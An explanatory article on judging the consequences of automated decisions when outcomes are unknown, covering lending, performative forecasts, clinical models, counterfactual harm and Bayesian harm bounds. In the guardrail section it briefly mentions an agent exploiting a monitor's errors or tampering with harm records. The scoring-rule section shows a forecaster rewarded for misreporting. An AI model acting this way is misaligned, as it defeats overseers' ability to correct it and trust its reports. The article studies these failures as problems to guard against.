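# Evaluating the consequences of an automated decision when its designer does not fully know the final outcomes

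## Decisions, outcomes and what a designer can fail to know

An automated decision is a choice that a computer system makes, or largely settles, in place of a person, such as whether to lend money, whether to page a nurse, where to move a robot arm next, or whether to delete a database table. Many of these systems use machine learning, which derives the decision rule from past examples instead of having a person write it. Evaluating the consequences of a decision means finding out what happens to people or things because of it, and whether another decision would have turned out better. The designer (the people who build and configure the system, as distinct from those who use it or are affected by its decisions) often cannot say what the final outcomes are.

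Lending is a good case for learning the vocabulary, partly because it is so heavily automated. At Upstart, an American company whose models assess borrowers for banks and credit unions, 91% of loans in the third quarter of 2025 needed no human intervention from the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*.

### One refused loan

Suppose the owner of a small bakery applies for a loan to buy a second oven. A model uses her credit history to estimate a 14% chance that she will default within two years. The lender classifies every applicant above 10% as "high risk" and refuses them. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between risk score, assessment, decision and outcome, because a score affects people only through what somebody does with it. The same score would have led to a different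 decision at a lender with a limit of 15%, or at one that charges risky applicants more instead of refusing them.

The immediate effect of the refusal is that the baker does not get the money. According to Fincap, a British source on financial capability, 57% of people declined by a lender find credit elsewhere, while others cut their spending, use up savings, borrow from family or go to unlicensed money lenders. The final outcome is how the refusal ultimately affects the baker and her business. Lenders rarely measure such outcomes. Raji and colleagues list default within two years as the outcome for lending, but only people who got a loan can default. Even for them, default is a proxy outcome, a quantity measured in place of the final outcome because it is available sooner or is easier to measure.

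The refusal probably hurt business owners like her. Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena (2020), in *Credit and Income Inequality*, studied a large northern European bank that lends to small firms only when the applicant's credit score clears a cutoff. Owners just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a later gap in their incomes is plausibly due to the loan. Across 61,863 applications from 15,628 people, owners who were narrowly accepted earned about 11% more five years later than those who were narrowly refused. The estimate covers only people near the cutoff who borrowed from no other bank and applied again.

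Payday loans, which are small, very expensive short-term loans that lenders typically grant by automated decision, had the opposite effect. *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, by Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, made a similar comparison in the British market and found that narrowly accepted borrowers had more defaults, including on their other debts. A refusal can therefore leave one applicant poorer and keep another out of mounting debt, and a default probability does not estimate which will happen.

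### Four gaps in the designer's knowledge

A designer may be unaware of some possible outcomes. One who has planned only for loans to be repaid or defaulted on has not accounted for the refused applicant who goes to an unlicensed lender. In other fields, a complete list of outcomes is hardly possible. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give the example of surgical robots, where accidents often result from a combination of a faulty instrument, the surgeon's actions and the patient's medical history, and there are too many possible states to list. Philosophers use the term "limited awareness" for being unaware of some possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) point out that an agent cannot control which contingencies she is aware of, and that any growth in her awareness takes her by surprise. She cannot assign even a small probability to a particular event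 she has not thought of.

In other cases the designer knows what might happen but not how likely it is. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a model that IBM built to predict which employees would resign within six months. One employee, in Australia, had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data included nobody similar. A model still produces a prediction for such a person, but the prediction comes from the model's inductive bias, the built-in assumptions it uses to extrapolate where it has no examples. The team sent such rare cases to a human for inspection.

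The designer also cannot observe the outcome of the option not taken. Let $D=1$ if the lender grants the loan and $D=0$ if it refuses. Let $Y(1)$ be the baker's income in five years if she gets the loan, and $Y(0)$ her income then if she does not. The effect of the loan on her is the difference $Y(1)-Y(0)$. Once the lender refuses, only $Y(0)$ can occur, and $Y(1)$ becomes a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under the other decision. No later measurement can recover it. If the lender grants the loan a year later, that is a new decision about a person whose circumstances have changed. Statisticians call the inability to observe both outcomes for the same person the fundamental problem of causal inference. It also applies to decisions with more than two options, where only the chosen option's outcome can be observed.

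What researchers can estimate is an average over many people, the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)].$$

Researchers can estimate the average effect of a decision by comparing groups that are alike except for the decision, as Delis and colleagues did at the cutoff. The average doesn't show how the effect varies between people. An average gain of 2,000 euros could mean that every borrower gained 2,000, or that half gained 6,000 and the other half lost 2,000. A lender's own records don't supply the comparison between groups either. Card and Smith (2020) point out in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* that a bank can check who repaid among the people it accepted but never learns what the people it refused would have done. This problem is known as selective labels.

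The missing outcome does not always matter. Raji and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain, so a forecast of rain is enough to decide. A forecast is not enough when the effect of the decision is unknown. A homelessness service that ranks people by their risk of losing their home again without help is ranking them on $Y(0)$ alone, and the people at the top are not necessarily the ones who would benefit most from support. There are good reasons to help those at greatest risk first, but doing so is a value judgement, and a service that ranks people by risk score makes that judgement without stating it.

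Finally, outcomes can come too late, or by way of other people. Gathergood and colleagues followed borrowers month by month. For the first two to three months a payday loan slightly lowered the chance of missed payments and similar trouble; after that the pattern reversed, and borrowers were worse off for the rest of the year. An evaluation with a horizon of two months (the horizon is how far past the decision it looks) would have counted the loans a success. Card and Smith put the point in a formula. If $v(s)$ is the value of the state $s$ that the world is in at a given time, the worth of an action $a$ is

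$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_{t+1})\mid a],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The usual statistical tests of whether a lending model is fair, they argue, amount to setting $\gamma$ at 0 and counting nobody but the applicants. Raising $\gamma$ is easy on paper. In practice the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time, and forecasters do not know how good their own forecasts are.

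People's reactions are even harder for a lender to observe. In a New York Fed survey reported by Fortune (2025), 8.5% of respondents had needed credit but had not applied, because they expected a refusal. These people do not appear in any lender's records. Applying can itself lower people's credit scores, whether or not they get the loan, according to evidence from one British lender cited by Gathergood and colleagues. That harm cancels out of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ because it is the same under both decisions. When people act on a prediction in a way that changes the predicted outcome, which researchers call performativity, the prediction helps create the record later used to judge it.

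### Risk, epistemic uncertainty and safety

Varshney and Alemzadeh use "risk" for cases where nobody knows which outcome will occur but the probabilities are known, so one can calculate an expected cost. A lender with a million similar past loans is close to that position. Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing which outcomes are possible or how likely they are. More knowledge could in principle reduce it, though getting that knowledge may be impractical. Andy Stirling's scheme, as presented in IAI's *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty*, distinguishes "uncertainty", when the outcomes are known but their likelihoods are not, from "ignorance", when people do not know what they do not know. Epistemic uncertainty here covers both. Some decision theorists hold that a careful reasoner can express all of it as probabilities anyway, an objection that Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge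 while keeping the distinction.

Safety can be defined as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms, where an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its cost to people passes some threshold of severity. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) similarly describes reducing "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". Below the threshold, minimising expected cost is enough. For example, a web portal that picks the wrong headline only annoys a reader, and its designers can use data from millions of clicks to improve later choices. A wrong medical diagnosis can be severe enough to count as a harm, so its uncertainty matters as well as its expected cost.

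Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition of safety covers only immediate harm to people. If an advertising system shows someone a worse-paid job and she is worse off years later, they don't consider that a safety issue, because the consequence is delayed and only hypothetical. This keeps the concept manageable, but it could exclude harms like those from payday loans, which were also delayed and looked hypothetical until someone matched the loans to credit files.

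### Why a low average error is not enough

The standard way to judge a machine-learning model is to run it on examples with known answers and average its mistakes. For a model $h$ and $m$ examples, each with features $x_i$ and a true answer $y_i$, the quantity is

$$\text{average loss of } h=\frac{L(h(x_1),y_1)+L(h(x_2),y_2)+\dots+L(h(x_m),y_m)}{m},$$

where the loss $L$ measures how far the prediction is from the truth. Training tries to make this small, and a test on fresh examples checks that it stays small. Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why a small value can coexist with serious harm.

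The examples may come from conditions that differ from those in which the system will work. In the IBM project, some of the best predictors of resignation were contract terms that obliged staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. These terms predicted past resignations well but would have misled the firm once they expired. The team noticed this only because it had insisted on a model that people could read. Even when the examples come from the right population, they may include almost no cases from some parts of it, as with the employee in Australia, and mistakes in those parts barely affect the average error.

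An average error rate also describes performance over many cases, while a deployed system may handle only a few. If a clinic uses a diagnostic model with a 5% error rate on 20 patients, the binomial formula gives about a one in thirteen chance that three or more of them get a wrong answer. That is at least triple the advertised rate, and it can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model. Varshney argues that the maximum error matters more than the average when there are only a handful of patients.

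The deepest problem is the loss function $L$ itself, which measures the distance between prediction and truth but not consequences such as lost income or lost years of life. It also favors one party's interests over others'. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on loans for solar panels for poor rural households in India. The applicant wants approval whether or not she is likely to repay, the lender wants to approve only those who will repay, and society wants no group shut out. The usual loss matches the lender's interests. Adding applicants' surnames improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the model less fair, because surnames in that region reveal religion and caste.

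The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, is widely used in hospitals. Its developers reported a score above 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Raji and colleagues report that when outsiders checked it on other patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, enough for staff to learn to ignore them. Better accuracy would not have been enough to establish the system's consequences either, because the formula above has no term for what the nurse does after an alert or how the patient would have fared without one. Raji and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can evaluate the consequences of such a system in advance from its formal properties alone.

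### Good decisions that turn out badly

Like test scores, the result of a decision is an unreliable measure of its quality, because results also depend on luck. Stanford Engineering quotes Ron Howard, the founder of decision analysis, as saying that no one can rate a decision by the outcome that follows it. Whether a decision is good depends on what the decision maker knew, or could have found out, at the time.

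People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described to 20 students a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years, against 10 without it, so the choice is defensible on length of life alone. The students knew the odds, which were the same whether the man lived or died. Yet on a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the decision 0.85 on average when he lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap was larger,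 and it appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes can still be evidence about decisions, and Baron and Hershey allow two proper uses of them. A judge who does not know what the decision maker knew may reasonably take a disaster as a hint of carelessness. Someone who faces a run of similar choices can also learn the odds from results, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck is a way to learn how many are red. The second use suits automated systems well, because they make the same kind of decision thousands of times. A single default is little evidence about a lending rule, but a lender with records of ten thousand loans can estimate well how often the rule's borrowers default. Those records still provide no direct evidence about the people the rule refused.

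If a decision is good whenever it fits the decision maker's beliefs, then a designer with a poor model of the world seems to be excused. Card and Smith raise this objection against judging acts by their expected consequences. An evaluator therefore has to examine the designer's ignorance as well as the choice, and ask whether the designer could have reduced that ignorance with reasonable effort before the system went into use.

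### Who can evaluate, and when

In self-evaluation, a system assesses the consequences of its own actions. A robot does this when it tries out a movement in a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action. In outside evaluation, someone or something else assesses the consequences, such as an auditor, a regulator or a second program. Outsiders may know things that the designer does not (a debt adviser sees where refused borrowers go), but they may lack the information the system acted on. A system that evaluates itself has that information, but if its forecasts come from the same data as its decisions, gaps in that data affect both.

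Either kind of evaluation can take place before or after the act. Beforehand, there is still time to stop, but neither $Y(1)$ nor $Y(0)$ has happened, so the evaluation depends entirely on a forecast. Afterwards, one of the two may have been recorded, but the money has already been lent or the table deleted.

The evidence on how well any of this works comes from mathematical results, records of past decisions, randomised trials, laboratory tests of self-evaluation and outside evaluation, forecasts that people wrote before a system went live, and observation of systems in use.

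## What theory says about judging actions whose outcomes are unknown

Mathematics can show which questions about an action can't be answered even with unlimited data, and what an evaluator must assume to answer the others, but it can't predict what will happen to one refused baker.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Evaluating an action in advance means forecasting its outcome, and forecasts are hard to judge when they influence what they predict. This influence is called performativity, a term from the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is a performative utterance because saying the words performs the act. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's use in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and others. One of its examples is a navigation system that recommends the same quick route to so many drivers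 leaving a concert that the road jams. In another, a bank charges some customers more interest because its model rates them as risky, and the higher payments make default more likely.

A standard accuracy test assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a designer installs. The 2020 paper dropped that assumption. Write $\theta$ for the model's settings, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that arises once a model with those settings is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a case $z$. The performative risk is

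$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The settings appear twice because they shape both the predictions and the cases that test them.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases that the first model brings about. A lender that retrains its model every year on the latest loans will tend towards a stable model, if borrowers react smoothly enough to changes in it. The lender will then see no reason in its own records to switch. A different model might have brought about different cases and made smaller errors on them, but the lender would have to know how borrowers react to every possible model to find out. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework has no case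 without a deployed model, so it cannot express the effect of deployment. A designer could therefore minimise performative risk and still not know whether people would have been better off without the system.

When a forecast affects the outcome, sometimes no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified epidemic as an example. A forecaster publishes the probability $F$ of a large outbreak, and the government orders social distancing if $F$ is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes. If $F$ is above one half, the government acts and there is no outbreak, so the right number would have been 0. If $F$ is one half or less, the government does nothing and the outbreak comes, so the right number would have been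 1.

The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing the probability of an outbreak under each action, which is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The government orders distancing because it has the lower probability, and there is no outbreak. Both forecasts are correct, and they would have been correct whatever the government did. But only the forecast for the action taken can be checked against events, because the other action's outcome is counterfactual.

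Conditioning on the government's action works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through that action. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, a forecast conditional on the government's action alone would again be performative. The approach would also fail if an unmeasured cause affected both the action and the outbreak. Boeken and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows only which variables influence which others can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the conditioning variables block every such path between forecast and outcome.

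Getting a forecaster to report the correct numbers is a separate problem, because grading only the forecast for the chosen action can reward lying. Suppose a doctor asks how likely a patient is to recover under each of two treatments and will choose the one with the higher forecast. The true chances are 50% for the first treatment and 25% for the second. The doctor grades the forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast for the chosen treatment and the result, counting recovery as 1 and failure as 0. An honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for the first treatment and the true 25% for the second has an expected error of about 0.19, because the doctor then chooses the second treatment, whose result is easier to predict. The patient gets the worse treatment, and the false forecast can't be checked because the patient never received the first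 treatment.

Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual accuracy scores cannot rule out misreporting in general, even when correct conditional forecasts exist. To avoid misreporting in cases like the doctor's, they propose grading the forecaster mainly on how well the patient does and adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse treatment worth recommending. To set the bonus, the doctor has to know a minimum size for the difference between the treatments, which is part of what the doctor wanted to learn from the forecast.

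### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

Scholars have long disputed whether social events can be predicted accurately. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence events and still match them, but gave no efficient method for finding such forecasts. Perdomo (2025) gives one in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. The method works even when outcomes respond abruptly to the forecast, as long as they stay within a bounded range and the forecast does not change the features it is based on.

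"Accurate" here means calibrated, so that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, both overall and within each group on a chosen list. The forecaster may have to randomise to achieve this, and randomising makes it possible even for the epidemic that has no correct forecast. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each season to announce either 50% or 50.1%. The government acts only when the forecast is 50.1%, and outbreaks come only when it is 50%. Outbreaks therefore occur in about half the seasons, which matches the forecasts almost exactly. Anyone who noticed the pattern could use the forecasts to predict outbreaks perfectly, so the forecasts pass only those tests that treat two such close numbers nearly alike.

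Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In Perdomo's example, announcing a probability $p$ of up to 0.5 makes the true probability $p+0.01$, and announcing a higher one makes it $p-0.01$. A forecaster who randomises between 0.5 and a slightly higher number is calibrated, but the average squared error is about 0.25, which is no better than guessing. Always announcing 0 gives an error of only 0.01, because the event then happens in 1% of cases. Always announcing 1 gives the same error, because the event then happens in 99% of cases. If the event is a loan default, the two forecasts are equally accurate, but the second causes 99% of borrowers to default instead of 1%. A designer who cares about defaults therefore has to include them in the loss function, as Perdomo's framework allows.

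The same thing can happen with a model in a clinic. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives the therapy only to patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment. But their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

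In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group lived for six months. Under the new policy, only the slow group gets radiotherapy, and 60 of them still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. A common measure of the model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though 20 more patients die within six months, so a hospital that monitored only this score would conclude that the model was working better. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

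The reverse can also occur when doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Fewer of them then have heart attacks, so the model seems to have become less accurate. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out whether the AUC rises or falls in each case.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises, the model was | If the AUC falls, it was |
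|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a bad forecast | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

These verdicts hold only in a very simple setting, where the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real clinics rarely meet these conditions, and the paper recommends the table only for checking afterwards whether a model that wasn't properly evaluated beforehand may have done harm. Even in other settings, interpreting a change in accuracy requires knowing how treatment changed and what the treatment does.

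Calibration behaves differently from the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment in this setting either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that remains perfectly calibrated has therefore made no difference to outcomes. In the invented example, forecast survival for patients with fast tumours was 40% and actual survival fell to 20%, so a calibration check would have exposed the problem. That check would have been convincing only if nothing else at the hospital had changed in the meantime.

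Self-fulfilling predictions also remove the evidence that might correct them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Stem-cell transplant recipients fall below that threshold. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives them ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds a case in which the prediction changes how a patient dies but not whether they survive. Doctors withdraw treatment from someone who would have died anyway. The death seems to confirm the prediction, but the doctors have learned nothing about whether it was right.

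### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

In the radiotherapy example, the deaths count as harm because those patients would have lived longer under the old policy. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build a general definition on this comparison. They start from a standard account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Let $Y_a$ be the outcome after action $a$, let $Y_{\bar a}$ be the outcome the same person would have had after a default action $\bar a$, such as no treatment, and let $U$ be the value of an outcome to her. If $U$ depends only on the outcome, the expected harm of $a$ is

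$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;U(Y_{\bar a})-U(Y_a)\}\big].$$

Taking the maximum with zero prevents one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. The expected benefit is the same expression with the two values swapped. Subtracting the expected harm from the expected benefit gives the difference in expected value between the action and the default.

Suppose 50 in 100 people recover from a disease untreated. Drug A cures 10 of the others and harms nobody. Drug B cures 30 of the others but kills 20 who would have recovered. Both drugs raise recovery from 50 to 60 in 100, so recovery rates alone don't distinguish them. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, drug A has an expected benefit of 0.1 and no harm, while drug B has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0.2. Richens and colleagues let a decision maker subtract $\lambda$ times the harm from the value of each action, where $\lambda$ is how strongly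 she wants to avoid causing harm. At $\lambda=1$, drug A scores 0.6 and drug B 0.4. Someone who thinks only the number of survivors matters would set $\lambda$ at 0 and be indifferent between the drugs, and that view is consistent with the mathematics.

Avoiding harm is also different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her automated assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, and it shrinks or cancels her investment if the penalty is high enough. It treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm,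 measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces her expected return, and it makes the clever trade if the penalty is high enough.

The paper's main theorem concerns "factual objectives", which score an action using only the action, the circumstances and the result. Examples are expected profit, survival rates and user ratings. The theorem is that, for any factual objective, conditions could change so that maximising it causes needless harm, meaning that some other action would have caused less harm without lowering expected value. Retraining under the new conditions does not prevent this. The theorem requires at least three available actions, including the default, and a person who cares enough about results to prefer a good result under any of the three to a bad result under another.

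The two drugs show why. A designer who knows that drug B kills people could add a penalty for deaths after drug B. Suppose conditions then change and the drugs' effects swap, so that A cures 30 and kills 20 while B cures 10 and kills nobody. Recovery is still 60 in 100 for both, so the records look the same as before, but the penalty now pushes the system towards the drug that kills. Distinguishing the two situations requires a model of why each patient recovered or died. The theorem establishes that some harmful change exists for every factual objective, but not how likely such a change is, so it does not show that a particular system will become harmful in practice.

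Richens and colleagues also applied the definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model of dose and response that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a strong aversion to harm ($\lambda=100$), the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A slightly lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. The trials did not measure this harm, so the 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how each treated patient would have fared untreated.

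A serious objection to using the definition is that even a perfect trial could not show how much harm a drug does. For either drug, the trial would show that 60 in 100 people recover with it and 50 in 100 without it. Those figures are compatible with a drug that kills nobody, but also with one that kills 40 of the 50 who would have recovered without it and cures all 50 who would have died. Adding more patients would not narrow the range. Richens and colleagues accept that calculating harm requires a causal model, and that without one it is only possible to calculate an upper limit.

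The result also depends on the default action. A mediocre drug may be harmless compared with no treatment and harmful compared with the standard drug, so whoever chooses the default partly decides the result. A rival definition compares the outcome with a default level of wellbeing and with the other actions available. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes implies harm where there is none and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

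### Bounding harm when several theories fit the data

A designer usually has several causal models that fit the data and does not know which is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how an outside program could block dangerous actions despite this uncertainty. The program keeps a list of theories about the world and gives each a prior probability, which it updates to a posterior probability as observations come in. Each theory implies some probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Harm can be any event that either happens or does not, so the method does not depend on the definition of harm above. The aim is to find a number that the true probability of harm is unlikely to exceed.

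An obvious way to estimate an action's risk is to average the theories' estimates, weighted by their posteriors, but the average can be too low if the correct theory has a small weight. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Using the most pessimistic member's estimate would be safe, but it would let the least plausible member veto every action. Their two main results are ways to decide which theories' pessimistic estimates to consider.

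Proposition 3.3 applies when observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and the true theory is in a finite or countable list of distinct theories, with a prior above zero. The program multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. Once there is enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this bound, but the proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough. The independence assumption fails for most agents that learn by acting, because their actions affect what they observe next.

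Proposition 4.5 does not assume independence. The program ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If the true theory had a prior $p^*>0$ and $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta p^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at every step and for every action the program considers. This is because the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta p^*$ is at most $\delta$. Otherwise, its posterior always exceeds $\alpha$, so the program keeps it.

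Take three theories and one proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior as a fraction of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.7/0.7 = 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1/1.0 = 0.1 |

The average probability of harm is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.077. With $\alpha=0.15$, the program drops the third theory and the bound is 0.05, which is lower than the average. With $\alpha=0.05$, it keeps all three theories and the bound is 0.6. A rule that blocks any action with a harm probability above 0.1 would allow this action if it used the average or the first bound, but block it if it used the second. The method of Proposition 3.3 would also block it, because the third theory has the largest product (0.1 × 0.6).

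The answer therefore depends on the choice of $\alpha$, and the proposition shows how strong a guarantee each choice gives. If the three theories started with equal priors, the bound would hold with a probability of just under 85% for $\alpha=0.05$ and just under 55% for $\alpha=0.15$. A 95% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below about 0.017. With a thousand equally likely theories, it would need an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and some very improbable pessimistic theories would then influence the program's decisions.

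Both propositions require the true theory to be on the list, which is the assumption a designer is least able to check. A designer who has never thought of unlicensed lenders will not list a theory in which refused applicants borrow from one. With independent data, the posterior would then concentrate on the listed theories that best fit the observations, and these may still be wrong about harm. The method handles uncertainty among known possibilities but does not address the limited awareness that Steele and Stefánsson describe.

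Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on an "exploding bandit". A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, called arms, whose payouts the player has to learn. Their version had 10 arms. Each arm's average payout depended on 10 known yes-or-no features and on a hidden list of which features count toward it, which gave 1,024 possible theories. If a payout exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended in a "death". The limit was about equal to the expected average payout of the best arm, so profit and safety conflicted. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the team ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

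A guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. Reward rose as the guardrail became more permissive, but began to fall at the loosest threshold because early deaths cut off later rewards. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the simple average, which it was meant to improve on. At large values, it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was one half. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proposition guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ is above about 0.001.

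The team also gave one guardrail the true theory, which no real designer would have. Even that guardrail allowed many deaths when it accepted any action with a harm probability of up to 0.1. A limit that looks strict for one decision may be lax over many, because 25 actions at that limit carry a combined 93% chance of death.

The experiment favoured the method because the true theory was always on the list and the list was short enough to compute every posterior. The paper sets out six open problems for realistic systems. Designers would need to limit how far the bound overstates harm, since a few strange theories that fit the data could block useful actions indefinitely. They would need to estimate the posteriors, and to find the cautious theory quickly enough to check each action before it happens. Full theories of the world are too large to handle, so designers would have to use partial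 ones. They would also need to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. A trained network that estimates the bound will make errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

Records of harm create a related difficulty. As long as the recording works, a theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when somebody records it fit the data equally well, so no amount of evidence can separate them. A small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both on the list. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as a harm, the guardrail could then block an agent's first attempt to tamper with them.

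### Inferring future choices from past ones

An outside evaluator may have only a record of what an agent did and know nothing about its internal theories. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much such a record reveals about the agent's choices in a new setting. They generously assume that the agent acts as if guided by a world model (separate proofs show that capable agents must contain one), that it always picks the action with the highest expected value under that model, and that the model is right about the effects of actions in the familiar setting. They also assume that the evaluator can measure what the agent is trying to maximise and has unlimited data.

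In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the results. Among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, the second treatment always works and the first works half the time. Among the rest, each works for one patient in three. The system therefore prefers the second treatment. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who all take another drug that gives them good blood pressure. These patients may differ in other ways from those whose blood pressure is naturally good, so the records don't show which treatment is better for them. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the records equally well. In one, the second treatment succeeds for 80% of the new patients and the first for 20%. In the other, the second succeeds for 40% and the first for 80%. The outsider cannot know which model the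 system has learned, or which treatment it will choose.

The outsider can still work out limits. The records show what happens to the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, but not to the other 60%. In the worst case for the second treatment, it fails for all of that 60% while the first works for all of them. The second then succeeds for 40% of patients overall and the first for 20% + 60% = 80%, so the outsider cannot rule out the first. If 80% of patients had already had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the worst case would have been 80% for the second treatment and 40% + 20% = 60% for the first. The outsider could then have been certain that the system would not choose the first treatment. In general, the outsider can learn more from the records when the new conditions occurred more often in the old setting. Watching the agent in several settings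 can narrow the limits further.

If the agent learns that something has changed, and the outsider knows which part of the environment changed but not how, the outsider cannot rule out any choice from the agent's past behaviour. Data on the new patients can restore some predictability. Relaxing the other assumptions widens the limits. In the medical example, the second treatment could be at most 40 percentage points worse than the first. That limit rises to 55 points if the system's beliefs about the familiar setting are only approximately right, given the degree of error the paper considers.

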